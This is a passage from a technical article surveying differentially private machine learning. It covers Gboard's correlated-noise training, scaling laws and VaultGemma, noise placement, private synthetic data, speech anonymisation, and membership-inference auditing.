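Xu and colleagues state these guarantees in a related measure called zero-concentrated DP. The ε values here are approximate, based on conversions that Google published for other models at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The changes are tiny, but they don't isolate the effect of DP, because Google compared each private model with the one it was replacing rather than with the same model trained without noise. Pretraining and other improvements may have made up for some of the accuracy lost to noise. In five European populations, where the older models only counted short sequences of words, the private networks raised accuracy by 8% to 12%.

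Xu and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the cohort shortcut. On more than three keyboard tasks, they compared training with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones per round and a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average was about the same, and the larger cohort did as well or slightly better. This supports the extrapolations for Reddit and speech, though those used different data and, for speech, a much larger model.

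### Noise that cancels across rounds

Google can't sample phones at random, because a phone can take part only when it is charging, idle and on an unmetered connection. The company therefore uses DP-FTRL, in which the noise in one round cancels part of the noise from earlier rounds.

A simple version shows how this works. In round t, the server adds up the clipped updates to get xₜ, then adds the noise zₜ − λzₜ₋₁. Each z is a fresh Gaussian draw with standard deviation s, and λ is between 0 and 1. After T rounds, the total noise in the model is

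$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(z_t-\lambda z_{t-1})=z_T+(1-\lambda)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}z_t ,$$

where z₀ = 0. With λ = 0.9, only a tenth of each earlier draw remains.

The cancellation also helps anyone who wants to remove the noise. If yₜ is the noisy sum in round t, an observer who has seen every round can calculate

$$y_t+\lambda y_{t-1}+\lambda^2y_{t-2}+\dots=z_t+\left(x_t+\lambda x_{t-1}+\lambda^2x_{t-2}+\dots\right).$$

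Each result contains only one draw of noise, but a user's update now appears in many results, with lengths C, λC, λ²C and so on. The combined length is at most C/√(1 − λ²), or about 2.3C when λ = 0.9, so s must be about 2.3 times as large as with independent noise.

The exchange is still worthwhile. If independent noise needs a standard deviation of 1 in every round, its sum over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 10. The correlated noise has a standard deviation of about 3.1 in a typical round, but its sum has a standard deviation of only 3.2. The finished model therefore contains about a third as much noise, with the same privacy guarantee for a user who takes part once.

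When a phone takes part in training again after only a few rounds, the effects of its contributions overlap, and hiding them requires more noise. Google therefore used a timer on each phone to make it wait, usually two to six days, before taking part again. The privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and the shortest gap between the rounds it joins, so the phones don't have to be a random sample.

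Google's first version of DP-FTRL used a fixed, tree-shaped pattern to cancel noise. Matrix factorisation instead searches for the pattern that leaves the least noise in the running total. Storing the past noise can require hundreds of vectors, each as large as the model. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) presents BLT, a method that reduces this to about four vectors by keeping a few fading sums of past noise.

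They compared the methods on next-word prediction for posts from the programming site Stack Overflow:

| Noise | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree pattern | 22.54% | 24.47% |
| BLT, four stored vectors | 23.13% | 24.83% |
| Matrix factorisation, 342 stored vectors | 23.21% | 24.86% |

*Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) reports 25.43% accuracy without DP on this benchmark. Matrix factorisation reduces the accuracy loss relative to that baseline from 2.9 percentage points to 2.2 at ε = 2, and from 1.0 to 0.6 at ε = 8.

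In *Beyond Square Roots*, Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues (2026) regenerate earlier noise from its random seed instead of storing it, to save more memory. A setting γ controls how much of the previous round's noise their method cancels, from none at 0 to all at 1. They find that the best γ is usually close to 1 when each round's noise can depend on only a few earlier rounds. They report higher accuracy than existing factorisations on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDb film reviews.

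### The same language with 20 times as many users

In Gboard, Google used better noise mainly to strengthen privacy while keeping accuracy about the same. McMahan, Xu and Zhang report these results:

| Population | Estimated users | Phones per round | Noise | Accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 6,500 | Tree | 5.80% | 9.29 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 6,500 | BLT | 5.87% | 3.93 |
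| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 3,000 | Tree | 13.58% | 11.27 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 3,000 | BLT | 13.76% | 10.19 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 6,000 | BLT | 13.66% | 8.19 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 6,500 | BLT | 13.86% | 1.25 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 12,000 | BLT | 13.96% | 0.98 |

The models for Brazil and Portugal had similar accuracy, but Brazil's best ε was about an eighth of Portugal's. Brazil has 20 times as many users, so each phone took part at most twice in 2,000 rounds, compared with up to six times in 320 rounds in Portugal. The larger population also allowed a larger cohort.

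In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) report ε values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than 30 Gboard models. Matrix factorisation lowered ε for the Spanish-language model in Spain from 5.37 to 3.42 without adding phones to each training round. By May 2025, Google had replaced all its older federated keyboard models with private ones.

Better public data hasn't made private data unnecessary. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes pretraining on artificial phone conversations written by a large language model. Before private training, this raised next-word accuracy by 22.8% in relative terms compared with pretraining on web text, but the advantage was only slight after private training. Xu and Zhang still consider training on real typing critical, so the objection that pretraining leaves little to learn from private data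 seems weaker here than for CIFAR-10.

### Fine-tuning models with hundreds of millions of parameters

Centralised fine-tuning starts with a much larger pretrained model. Bu and colleagues tested their clipping method on GPT-2 large, which has about 800 million parameters. In one task, E2E, the model turned a list of facts about a restaurant into a short description. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference text, was 66.84 without DP and 64.18 at ε = 3, a relative loss of about 4%.

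With the same clipping length and σ, the noise vector for GPT-2 large is 24 times as long as for McMahan's keyboard model. As on CIFAR-10, that length probably overstates the damage. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation s shifts every parameter of a model close to its best settings. The average increase in the model's error is roughly

$$\tfrac12\,s^2\,\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, and its trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature in every direction. A parameter that can change without affecting the error makes the noise vector longer but adds nothing to the trace. Extra parameters therefore do harm only if they add curvature.

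After pretraining, a model can already write fluent English, so fine-tuning may need to change it in only a few directions. A larger model may also start with better features and need fewer private training steps. Either advantage can outweigh the harm from adding noise to more parameters, so a larger model need not lose more accuracy, though it may not always lose less.

Clipping also works differently in these models. Bu and colleagues note that the best private results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a text classifier, came from a clipping length of only 0.1. This shortened every example's gradient at every step in the GPT-2 experiments, and about 20% to 60% of gradients on several RoBERTa tasks.

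Such a small limit doesn't necessarily slow learning, because these models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. If clipping shortens every gradient, halving the limit C halves both the signal and the noise, and Adam's division cancels the change. This is why Bu and colleagues could remove C from their method, which reduced the effort of tuning about fivefold.

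### Scaling laws for private training

A model trained from scratch has no pretrained features to build on, and it does badly if it is too large for its data and privacy budget. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how best to choose a model's size. They trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They used a privacy accountant to predict the results for other batch sizes, datasets and values of ε.

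The approximate number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$6\,M\,B\,S\,T,$$

where M is the number of parameters, B the number of text sequences in a batch, S the length of each sequence and T the number of steps. With fixed computation, a larger batch therefore requires a smaller model, shorter sequences or fewer steps. Private training needs large batches, so the model usually has to be smaller.

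With 10²² operations and 100 million sequences, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without DP. The usual advice for non-private training is 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. McKenna and colleagues found that 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeats of the same text, was typically best for ε between 1 and 10.

More computation eventually stops helping. For 100 million sequences at ε = 1, this happened at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. Larger batches need a larger σ, and the batch size at which their benefit fades grows roughly in proportion to

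$$N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T},$$

where N is the number of sequences. Doubling the data therefore doubles the useful batch size, while doubling ε raises it by only about 41%. Extra data helps little without the computation to process larger batches, and extra computation helps little without more data or a higher ε.

These choices can greatly affect the measured loss in performance from privacy. With 10 million sequences and 10¹⁹ operations, a model close to the size recommended for non-private training did very badly for most values of ε. McKenna and colleagues matched the best of three ordinary configurations with a fifth of the computation. Studies that use the same configuration for every ε can therefore overstate the performance loss.

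The laws are estimates from experiments that all used a batch size of 1,024. McKenna's team imitated larger batches by weakening the noise, which may underestimate how much larger batches help. The laws also assume that each person contributes one sequence. By these estimates, training a model with a billion parameters well at ε ≈ 10 would take data from a billion people and about 10²³ operations.

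### VaultGemma

Google used an updated version of these laws to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest openly released language model trained from scratch with DP. Its training data contained 13 trillion tokens, mostly in English. The guarantee was ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

There were roughly 13 billion such sequences, which helps explain why Google could use a much smaller ε than in McKenna's example with a billion people. But the guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Even if each copy fitted into one sequence, the basic rule for groups would allow an ε of 14 for all seven, with a much larger δ. Someone who appears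 in many documents has even less protection.

Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and a σ of 0.614. It used about 53,000 tokens per parameter, within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. Despite the model's billion parameters, the large batch kept the noise in the average gradient to about 4% of the signal's maximum possible length, though the real signal was probably much shorter.

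The benchmark scores still show a large loss:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no DP | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.16% | 49.28% | – |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

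VaultGemma scored 28.5 points below Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, but only 3.1 points below on SIQA. TriviaQA tests knowledge of particular facts, some of which may appear in only a few training sequences, and DP limits how much a model can learn from so few sequences. Random guessing would score about 33% on SIQA, which left less room for VaultGemma to score below Gemma 3.

The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates the effect of clipping and noise, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe. Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2, but this is only roughly true. VaultGemma did better than GPT-2 on TriviaQA but almost nine points worse on HellaSwag.

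In late 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* still used VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining. It includes VaultGemma alongside three ordinary models to test whether private pretraining affects how a model responds to sensitive text in later fine-tuning. VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't cover the fine-tuning text, so anyone who fine-tunes the model on private records needs to use DP again to protect them.

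## Adding noise to the data instead of the updates

DP-SGD and DP-FedAvg add noise during training. An organisation can instead add noise to the data and then train any model on the noisy data as usual. Every such model keeps the data's privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. However, the data must stay useful after the noise has hidden each person's record, whereas in DP-SGD only the sum of the gradients at each step must stay useful.

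### Noise on every pixel

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose that people add noise to their own images before sending them to anyone. The noise has to hide which of all possible images a person started with, and the two most different ones are all black and all white. The distance between those two is the sensitivity:

$$\sqrt{784\times 1^2}=28.$$

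For ε near 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard Gaussian formula then requires noise with a standard deviation of

$$28\times\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/0.00001)}}{1}\approx 136$$

on every pixel. Since a pixel's whole range is 1, the result looks like static. Even someone who knew that the original was either all black or all white could guess which only about 54% of the time. Real digits are much closer together than that, so a seven and a one would be even harder to tell apart. The noise has to hide everything about the image, including which digit it shows, and a classifier needs exactly that information.

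If the labels are public, a researcher could average the roughly 6,000 noisy sevens in the training set, but the noise would still be about 1.75 per pixel, which is more than the difference between black and white. A trusted party that averaged the original sevens and added noise once, at the same ε, would need only 0.023 per pixel, and the average seven would be clearly visible.

Smaller images need less noise. Shrinking each digit to 7 by 7 pixels lowers the sensitivity to 7, but the noise on each pixel is still about 34 times the full range of pixel values, and the digits are hard to read at that size even without noise.

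### How local privacy shrinks a dataset

When each person's data gets its own guarantee before leaving their hands, researchers call this local privacy. Better-designed noise can't remove most of the cost. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, proved limits that apply to every locally private method. For ε below 1, and leaving out constant factors, n people provide no more information than

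$$\varepsilon^2 n$$

people would without privacy. For many problems that involve estimating d numbers at once, the effective sample size falls further, to about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{d}.$$

A survey with one yes-or-no question is the mildest case. In randomised response, a technique from the 1960s, each person flips their answer with the same probability as in Sanyal and colleagues' label-flipping example. At ε = 0.5, 62% of answers are true. The researcher knows this percentage and can correct for it, but with 10,000 people the corrected count is still typically off by about 200. With central noise at the same ε, it would typically be off by only about ten. If about half the population would truthfully say "yes", the 10,000 randomised answers give an estimate roughly as precise as 600 truthful answers would.

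Duchi and colleagues prove that randomised response is an optimal way to estimate how common each of several answers is, so the loss of accuracy comes from local privacy rather than the method. Local privacy can still work for simple statistics about very large populations. Apple, for example, has used it to collect data on which emoji iPhone users type.

Images have far more dimensions. For MNIST, d = 784, so with ε = 0.5 the second formula reduces the 60,000 training images to the equivalent of about 19. This is a rough guide, because the formula leaves out constants and the proofs cover problems such as estimating averages, not training neural networks.

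Local privacy reduces accuracy even more when values have limited variance but no fixed range. The squared error of an estimated average normally falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people, but under local privacy it falls only in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many people instead of twice as many.

### Training a private generator

An organisation that people trust with their raw data doesn't need to protect each record separately. It can train a generator with DP and release artificial records, as in the experiments with synthetic faces. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in their practical guide, *How to DP-fy Your Data*, that engineers can inspect, label and debug synthetic data, which they can't do with private records. They can also train any number of models on the synthetic data without using more of the privacy budget,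 and the organisation doesn't have to release the generator.

This versatility also makes synthetic data harder to get right than a single private classifier, because people may use the data for purposes that nobody foresaw. Accuracy can fall at several stages.

The first loss comes from starting with a generator trained on public images. Ponomareva and colleagues consider it largely impractical to train a high-quality image generator from limited private data alone under strong privacy. Most successful methods therefore start with a pretrained one, and they do worse when the private images look very different from the public ones.

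Private training causes the second loss, because clipping and noise tend to smooth out fine textures and details. They also make generative adversarial networks (GANs) especially hard to train. In a GAN, one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training works only if the two stay evenly matched, and noise in the second network upsets this balance. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step, have mostly replaced GANs for this purpose.

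The third loss occurs when a new model learns from the generator's output. The generator can produce unlimited images, but the new model learns less from each extra batch because the same gaps and mistakes recur. The synthetic CelebA faces showed that this loss occurs even without DP. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that a classifier can perform poorly even when its training images score well on visual quality, and that statistical tests on private synthetic data can find effects that don't exist.

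Private Evolution avoids the second stage by never training a generator on private data. A public image generator first produces a set of candidates. The organisation matches each private image to the candidate it most resembles, counts the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the counts. It keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts, uses the generator to produce variations on them, and repeats the process. Each private image adds one match per round, so the sensitivity is 1, however many pixels the image has.

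On CIFAR-10, Private Evolution achieved visual quality at ε = 0.67 that had previously required an ε of about 32. But it can only select from images the public generator can produce. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue microscope images, classifiers trained on its output reached 79.56% accuracy at ε ≈ 7.6, compared with 91.1% at ε = 10 for an approach that used DP fine-tuning. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend Private Evolution for fewer than about 5,000 private images or for ε below 1, and DP fine-tuning of a diffusion model for larger datasets and higher values of ε.

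*DPImageBench* (2025), which compares 12 methods on nine datasets, also finds that diffusion models with public pretraining do best overall. Its main accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever classifier did best on the real test images. An organisation with only synthetic data could not choose its classifier this way.

Synthetic data can do better than direct private training. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* generates embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from images, instead of images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on 50,000 synthetic embeddings was consistently more accurate than one produced by DP fine-tuning. The pretrained network had already extracted the useful features, so the generator had much less to learn than it would from whole images.

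Results that seem to avoid these losses need checking. DPGEN, a 2022 method, randomised the training images, then trained a generator on them without DP-SGD. Another team later showed that the finished model was not differentially private and identified several places where it leaked information.

### Five places to add noise

Jarin and Eshete (2021), in *DP-UTIL*, compared noise at five points: on the training inputs, on the function that training minimises (the objective), on the gradients, on the finished parameters, and on the model's predictions. They measured utility loss in relative terms, as the share of the non-private accuracy that disappears. For logistic regression at ε = 1, they report these losses:

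| Where the noise enters | COVID-19 test result, two classes | Loan grade, seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About 0% | 54% |
| Objective | 14.5% | 36.8% |
| Gradients | 12.9% | 36% |
| Finished parameters | 20.1% | – |
| Predictions | About 0% | About 0% |

Input noise did not measurably reduce accuracy on one dataset, but reduced it more than gradient noise did on the other. The first result doesn't contradict the pixel example, because the experiments protected each record much more weakly. In Jarin and Eshete's formulas, the input noise shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas noise that protects each record individually can't depend on how many other people contributed. The stated ε therefore applies to the trained model, not to the noisy records.

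Prediction noise lowered accuracy least on every dataset. Jarin and Eshete implemented it by splitting the data into 30 or 40 parts, training a separate model on each, and adding noise to the models' votes. One person's record affects only one vote, so a little noise can hide it when most of the models agree. However, the formula covers a single prediction, and making thousands would use far more of the privacy budget. Prediction noise also tended to leak more to an attack that tried to identify training records.

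The image results in *DP-UTIL* are mainly of historical interest. The neural network had two hidden layers of 64 units and reached only 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without privacy protection, when good networks exceeded 95%. It had so little accuracy to lose that the experiment can't show which noise location would be best for a modern network.

### Noise on a classifier's outputs

Rao and colleagues aimed to protect the training images while leaving their labels public. They added noise to the class probabilities that the network outputs rather than to the pixels.

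For each CIFAR-10 training image, the network calculates ten probabilities p, one for each class. The method replaces them with a random set of ten probabilities,

$$\tilde p\sim\operatorname{Dir}(r\,p+\alpha\mathbf 1),$$

where Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to 1. The researchers fix α at 3 and make r as large as the privacy budget allows. A stricter budget requires a smaller r, which makes the random probabilities depend less on the true ones. The network then compares the random probabilities with the correct label and updates its parameters, with no clipping and no noise on the gradient.

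This needs little noise because ten probabilities can change by a distance of at most √2 (their sensitivity), whatever the size of the image. Rao and colleagues also prove that, on average, the noise shortens the error signal at the network's outputs without changing its direction, so a higher learning rate can largely compensate. Clipping in DP-SGD can change the direction as well as the length.

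The reported accuracies are far higher than those of De and colleagues, who used DP-SGD with a 40-layer network:

| ε on CIFAR-10 | Noise on outputs, labels public | DP-SGD, images and labels protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.96% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 86.34% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 88.17% | 73.5% |
| 8 | 88.61% | 81.4% |
| No privacy | 92.35% | Over 95% |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that DP-SGD gives strictly stronger protection than their method, because it hides both a person's image and its label, while theirs treats labels as public. Public labels are harmless when the categories are "frog" or "lorry", but the researchers also tested their method on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images labelled with diagnoses. They argue that diagnoses may already be available through public health registries. Where they are not, many patients would care more about hiding the diagnosis than the picture.

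The privacy proof also has a gap. It treats everything after the random draw as post-processing, which is valid only if later calculations don't use the private image again, but the gradient calculation does. In a network whose first layer connects to every pixel, for example, each first-layer unit's update is a weighted sum of the raw images in the batch, and the noise changes only the weights in that sum. DP-SGD avoids this problem by clipping the complete gradient and adding noise to it.

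The DermaMNIST network also used batch normalisation, which mixes information across images, and the proof doesn't account for this either. The true ε of these models is therefore unclear, so the 27-point advantage at ε = 1 isn't a reliable measure of the accuracy gained by leaving labels public.

### Sharing speech in another voice

A recording reveals both who is speaking and what they say. In *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) protect only the speaker's identity. Their system converts a recording into a transcript and a speaker embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers that describes the voice. It changes the embedding under local differential privacy, and a speech synthesiser then reads the unchanged transcript aloud in the new voice.

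Adding noise to the embedding runs into the same problem as adding noise to pixels. The researchers limit each embedding to a length of 18.5, so two voices can be up to 37 apart. For the type of noise they use, the average length of the noise is

$$\frac{2{,}048\times 37}{\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 1 this is about 76,000, or roughly 4,000 times the length of the longest embedding. Even at ε ≈ 4,700, the noise is about as strong as the voice information. Below an ε of about 2,600, adding more noise no longer made speakers harder to identify. Tsaprazlis and colleagues suspect that the synthesiser was failing by then and producing generic speech.

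Their second method replaces the voice with one of 527 public donor voices. It chooses a donor with probability proportional to

$$e^{\varepsilon s/4},$$

where s is the similarity between the donor's voice and the speaker's, on a scale from −1 to 1. At ε = 1, the most similar donor is at most 1.65 times as likely as the least similar one. The method needs only one similarity score for each donor, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as the embedding gets longer. The synthesiser also always receives a real voice.

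With donor voices, an attacker trying to match recordings to speakers did no better than guessing at values of ε up to about 100. The formal guarantee is very weak at such a high ε, so this result shows only that the attackers in the experiment failed. Donor selection also works at small ε, where the guarantee is meaningful, but the new voice then has almost nothing in common with the original. In a test with 100,000 artificial donor voices, the average similarity between the original and new voices was 0.004 for a randomly chosen donor, 0.216 at ε = 10 and 0.665 at ε = 50.

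Both methods left the content of the speech largely intact, as expected when the transcript passes through unchanged. The word error rate stayed below 8%, and accuracy at recognising what a speaker wanted, such as setting an alarm, changed by less than 2.5 points.

Emotion recognition was the only task with a meaningful trade-off. As the noise on the embedding increased, angry, happy and sad speech became harder to recognise, while neutral speech became easier, which suggests that the noise made the speech less expressive. Using donor voices largely avoided this loss.

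Privacy also weakens as a person's recordings accumulate if the system picks a new donor for each one, because each choice reveals a little more about the speaker. A person with 400 recordings at ε = 1 each has a total ε of 400 under simple composition. Reusing one donor for each person keeps the total at 1, but the system must then know in advance which recordings belong to the same person. Tsaprazlis and colleagues also did not test an attacker who retrains a recognition system on the altered speech. Such an attacker could do better at high ε than the one they tested.

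The guarantee doesn't cover the words. Vocabulary and phrasing can identify a speaker, and someone who mentions their name and address in a recording still reveals both, even though the voice is different.

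## How much privacy the lost accuracy buys

Losing ten points of accuracy at ε = 1 can be better than losing two at ε = 8 if the stronger guarantee makes the model much harder to attack. The usual test is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tries to work out whether it was in the training set. If the model was trained on cancer patients, a correct answer could reveal a diagnosis.

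### The best an attacker can do

Suppose that a coin toss decides whether a record goes into the training set. The attacker then studies the trained model and answers "in" or "out". Let t be the probability of answering "in" when the record is in, and f the probability of answering "in" when it is out. DP limits both kinds of correct answer:

$$t\le e^{\varepsilon}f+\delta,\qquad 1-f\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-t)+\delta .$$

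Adding the two and rearranging limits the attacker's advantage, t − f:

$$t-f\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The attacker is right with probability (1 + t − f)/2, so the best possible success rate is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This limit covers every DP method, including the least private one that ε allows. Gaussian noise gives more privacy than that worst case. The table compares the general limit with the exact figure for a single release with Gaussian noise, at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column ignores δ and assumes an attacker who initially sees a 1% chance that the record is in the dataset.

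| ε | Best success, any DP method | Best success, one Gaussian release | Highest belief after starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 55% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 64% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | 97% |

The two success rates differ so much because ε describes unlucky outcomes rather than typical ones. Occasionally the noise hides very little, and ε has to cover all such cases except those about as rare as δ. Over many steps with plenty of noise, DP-SGD behaves roughly like one Gaussian release, so the Gaussian figures often estimate its average risk better.

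By those figures, going from ε = 8 to ε = 1 cuts the attacker's best success rate from 80% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same change lowered the accuracy of De and colleagues' pretrained networks by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.5 points on CIFAR-100.

### Guarantees and real attacks in 2019

*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) measured how much known attacks could reveal about the training data at different values of ε. The paper tested logistic regression and small neural networks on CIFAR-100 and on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, with 10,000 training records from each. One attack used imitation models to estimate how confident a model tends to be about its training records. A simpler attack classified a record as training data whenever the model's error on it was below the model's average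 training error.

On CIFAR-100, the neural network trained without DP classified all its training images correctly but only 16.8% of new ones. Training with DP reduced that 16.8% by about a quarter at ε = 100, and some loss remained even at ε = 1,000. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that settings with little accuracy loss gave meaningless privacy guarantees, and that the models were useless when the guarantees were strong.

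The attacks were nevertheless far less successful than the guarantees allowed. At ε = 1,000, where the formal limit permits near-certainty, the simpler attack had an advantage of 0.40 against the neural network and 0.10 against logistic regression. The low figure for logistic regression isn't due to DP, because the model leaked little even without it. Of the records that the attack labelled "in" for the non-private version, only 56% were in the training data, when guessing would give 50%.

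For the neural network, the noise made training images harder to identify. Without DP, the attack correctly identified 7,716 of the 10,000 training images, and 94% of the images it labelled as training data were in the training set. At ε = 1,000, an attacker who combined five separately trained models and kept only their unanimous answers correctly identified 2,386, and 82% of the images labelled as training data were in the training set.

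Jayaraman and Evans compared their results with an older limit on the advantage, e^ε − 1. When ε is above 0.69, this limit exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, so it excludes no attack. The tighter formula allows an advantage of at most 0.46 at ε = 1, so their charts exaggerate the gap between the limit and the measured advantage at small ε. At ε = 50 or more, both formulas allow an almost perfect attack, so the gap remains whichever one is used. The proofs could overstate the risk, or the attacks could have been too weak. Jayaraman and Evans warned that better attacks might find more leakage.

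### The case for a weak guarantee

Ponomareva and colleagues argue that any finite ε is better than no formal guarantee. They call an ε of up to 1 strong and one of up to 10 reasonable for many applications. Above 10, they consider the formal guarantee weak or absent, and say an organisation may also need to remove sensitive data before training or test the model against attacks. These tiers are meant for user-level privacy, or for data with at most one example per person, so they don't apply directly to most of the results on faces and X-rays.

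Their evidence includes two experiments. In one, on large language models, an ε of 320 cut the success of attacks that extract training text by a factor of 15. In the other, even an ε of a billion substantially reduced memorisation.

Large values of ε can stop these attacks because extracting text is much harder than answering a yes-or-no question. Suppose one training record contains a random ten-digit number. An attacker has a one in 10 billion chance of guessing it from a model trained without that record. Training on the record at ε = 8 can multiply that chance by at most 2,981, to about three in 10 million, plus δ. A membership attacker starts with a 50% chance of being right, so the same ε guarantees almost no protection.

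Ponomareva and colleagues also cite evidence that ordinary methods of preventing overfitting can sometimes block membership attacks about as well as DP with a large ε, and with less computation. This weakens their case, but a model that resists current attacks may still be vulnerable to future ones. A DP guarantee covers those too, even if its limit is loose.

Later accuracy results have also made part of the 2019 conclusion out of date. Jayaraman and Evans's CIFAR-100 network needed ε = 100 to reach about 13% accuracy, while De and colleagues' network reached 70.3% at ε = 1. The main differences are that De's team pretrained on ImageNet, used five times as many private images, and did not first reduce each image to 50 numbers, as Jayaraman and Evans did. Google's keyboard models in Brazil reached an ε of about 1 with no loss of accuracy compared with earlier private models.

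Ponomareva and colleagues cite a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model that lost only about 3% of its performance, in relative terms, at ε = 6.7. Training from scratch is harder. A T5 language model lost 34% in pretraining at ε = 6.06, although its performance on a later task did not suffer when researchers fine-tuned it without DP. Models with strong guarantees can now be useful when there are good public features or millions of users. Developers who have a small dataset and neither of these advantages must still choose between a strong guarantee and a useful model, much as they did in 2019.

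### Measuring leakage with planted records

To measure leakage, an auditor plants a record, called a canary, that a model is likely to memorise. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without, then tries to tell the two groups apart. The auditor's error rates give a lower limit on the true ε, while the privacy accountant gives an upper limit.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier audits had come within about 30% of the proved ε. The first such audits let the auditor choose the canary's gradient directly, which few real attackers could do. Later ones came close even when the auditor saw only the final model. The accounting for DP-SGD is therefore fairly tight against a strong enough attacker.

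Their own audits used planted images and only the final model. They trained 400 models for each audit, all with a proved ε of 10, and repeated the audits with a filter that removed unusual training records:

| Dataset and planted image | Measured ε, DP-SGD | Measured ε, with filter | Test accuracy, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, blank | 3.71 | 0 | 98.64% → 97.89% |
| MNIST, wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.64% → 97.89% |
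| CIFAR-10, wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 71.37% → 70.61% |
| CIFAR-10, altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 70.75% → 70.14% |
| CIFAR-10, built from rare pixel patterns | 2.93 | 0 | 71.02% → 70.86% |

After each pass through the data, the filter drops the five images with the largest gradients in each class, which removes 8% to 10% of the training set in total. Modi and colleagues prove that the privacy guarantee stays at ε = 10. The size of an image's gradient depends only on that image and the model, which is already private, so two datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one record after filtering.

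The measured values are imprecise. Modi and colleagues chose the attack's cut-off using the same models on which they measured its success, and assumed that the attack's errors followed a Gaussian pattern. When they used separate models for the two steps and dropped the Gaussian assumption, the measured ε for MNIST fell from 3.71 to 0.18. With 1,000 models instead of 400, the first method gave 4.01 and the second gave 0.89. Without the Gaussian assumption, a test with 400 models can't demonstrate an ε much above 4 at 95% confidence, even if the attack never makes a mistake.

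A measured ε of zero therefore doesn't prove that a model leaks nothing. The filter works mainly by finding and deleting the canary, and an attacker who knows about the filter may be able to exploit it. Modi and colleagues planted 1,100 gradients in two groups that cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group, which exposed the other and raised the measured ε from 4.43 to 27.26. This value applies to the whole group of records, so it doesn't contradict the proved ε of 10 for one record. The attack required direct control of gradients, and Modi and colleagues could not reproduce it with planted images.

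Deleting unusual records could also hurt the rare groups for which DP-SGD already works poorly. Modi and colleagues found that this effect was mild when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

### A minimum noise level for one pass

In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk prove that too little noise always leaves a strong enough attacker with a substantial advantage. Their theorem covers one pass through shuffled data, divided into M batches with one update each. Either the noise multiplier satisfies

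$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}},$$

or the attacker's advantage is at least

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\right).$$

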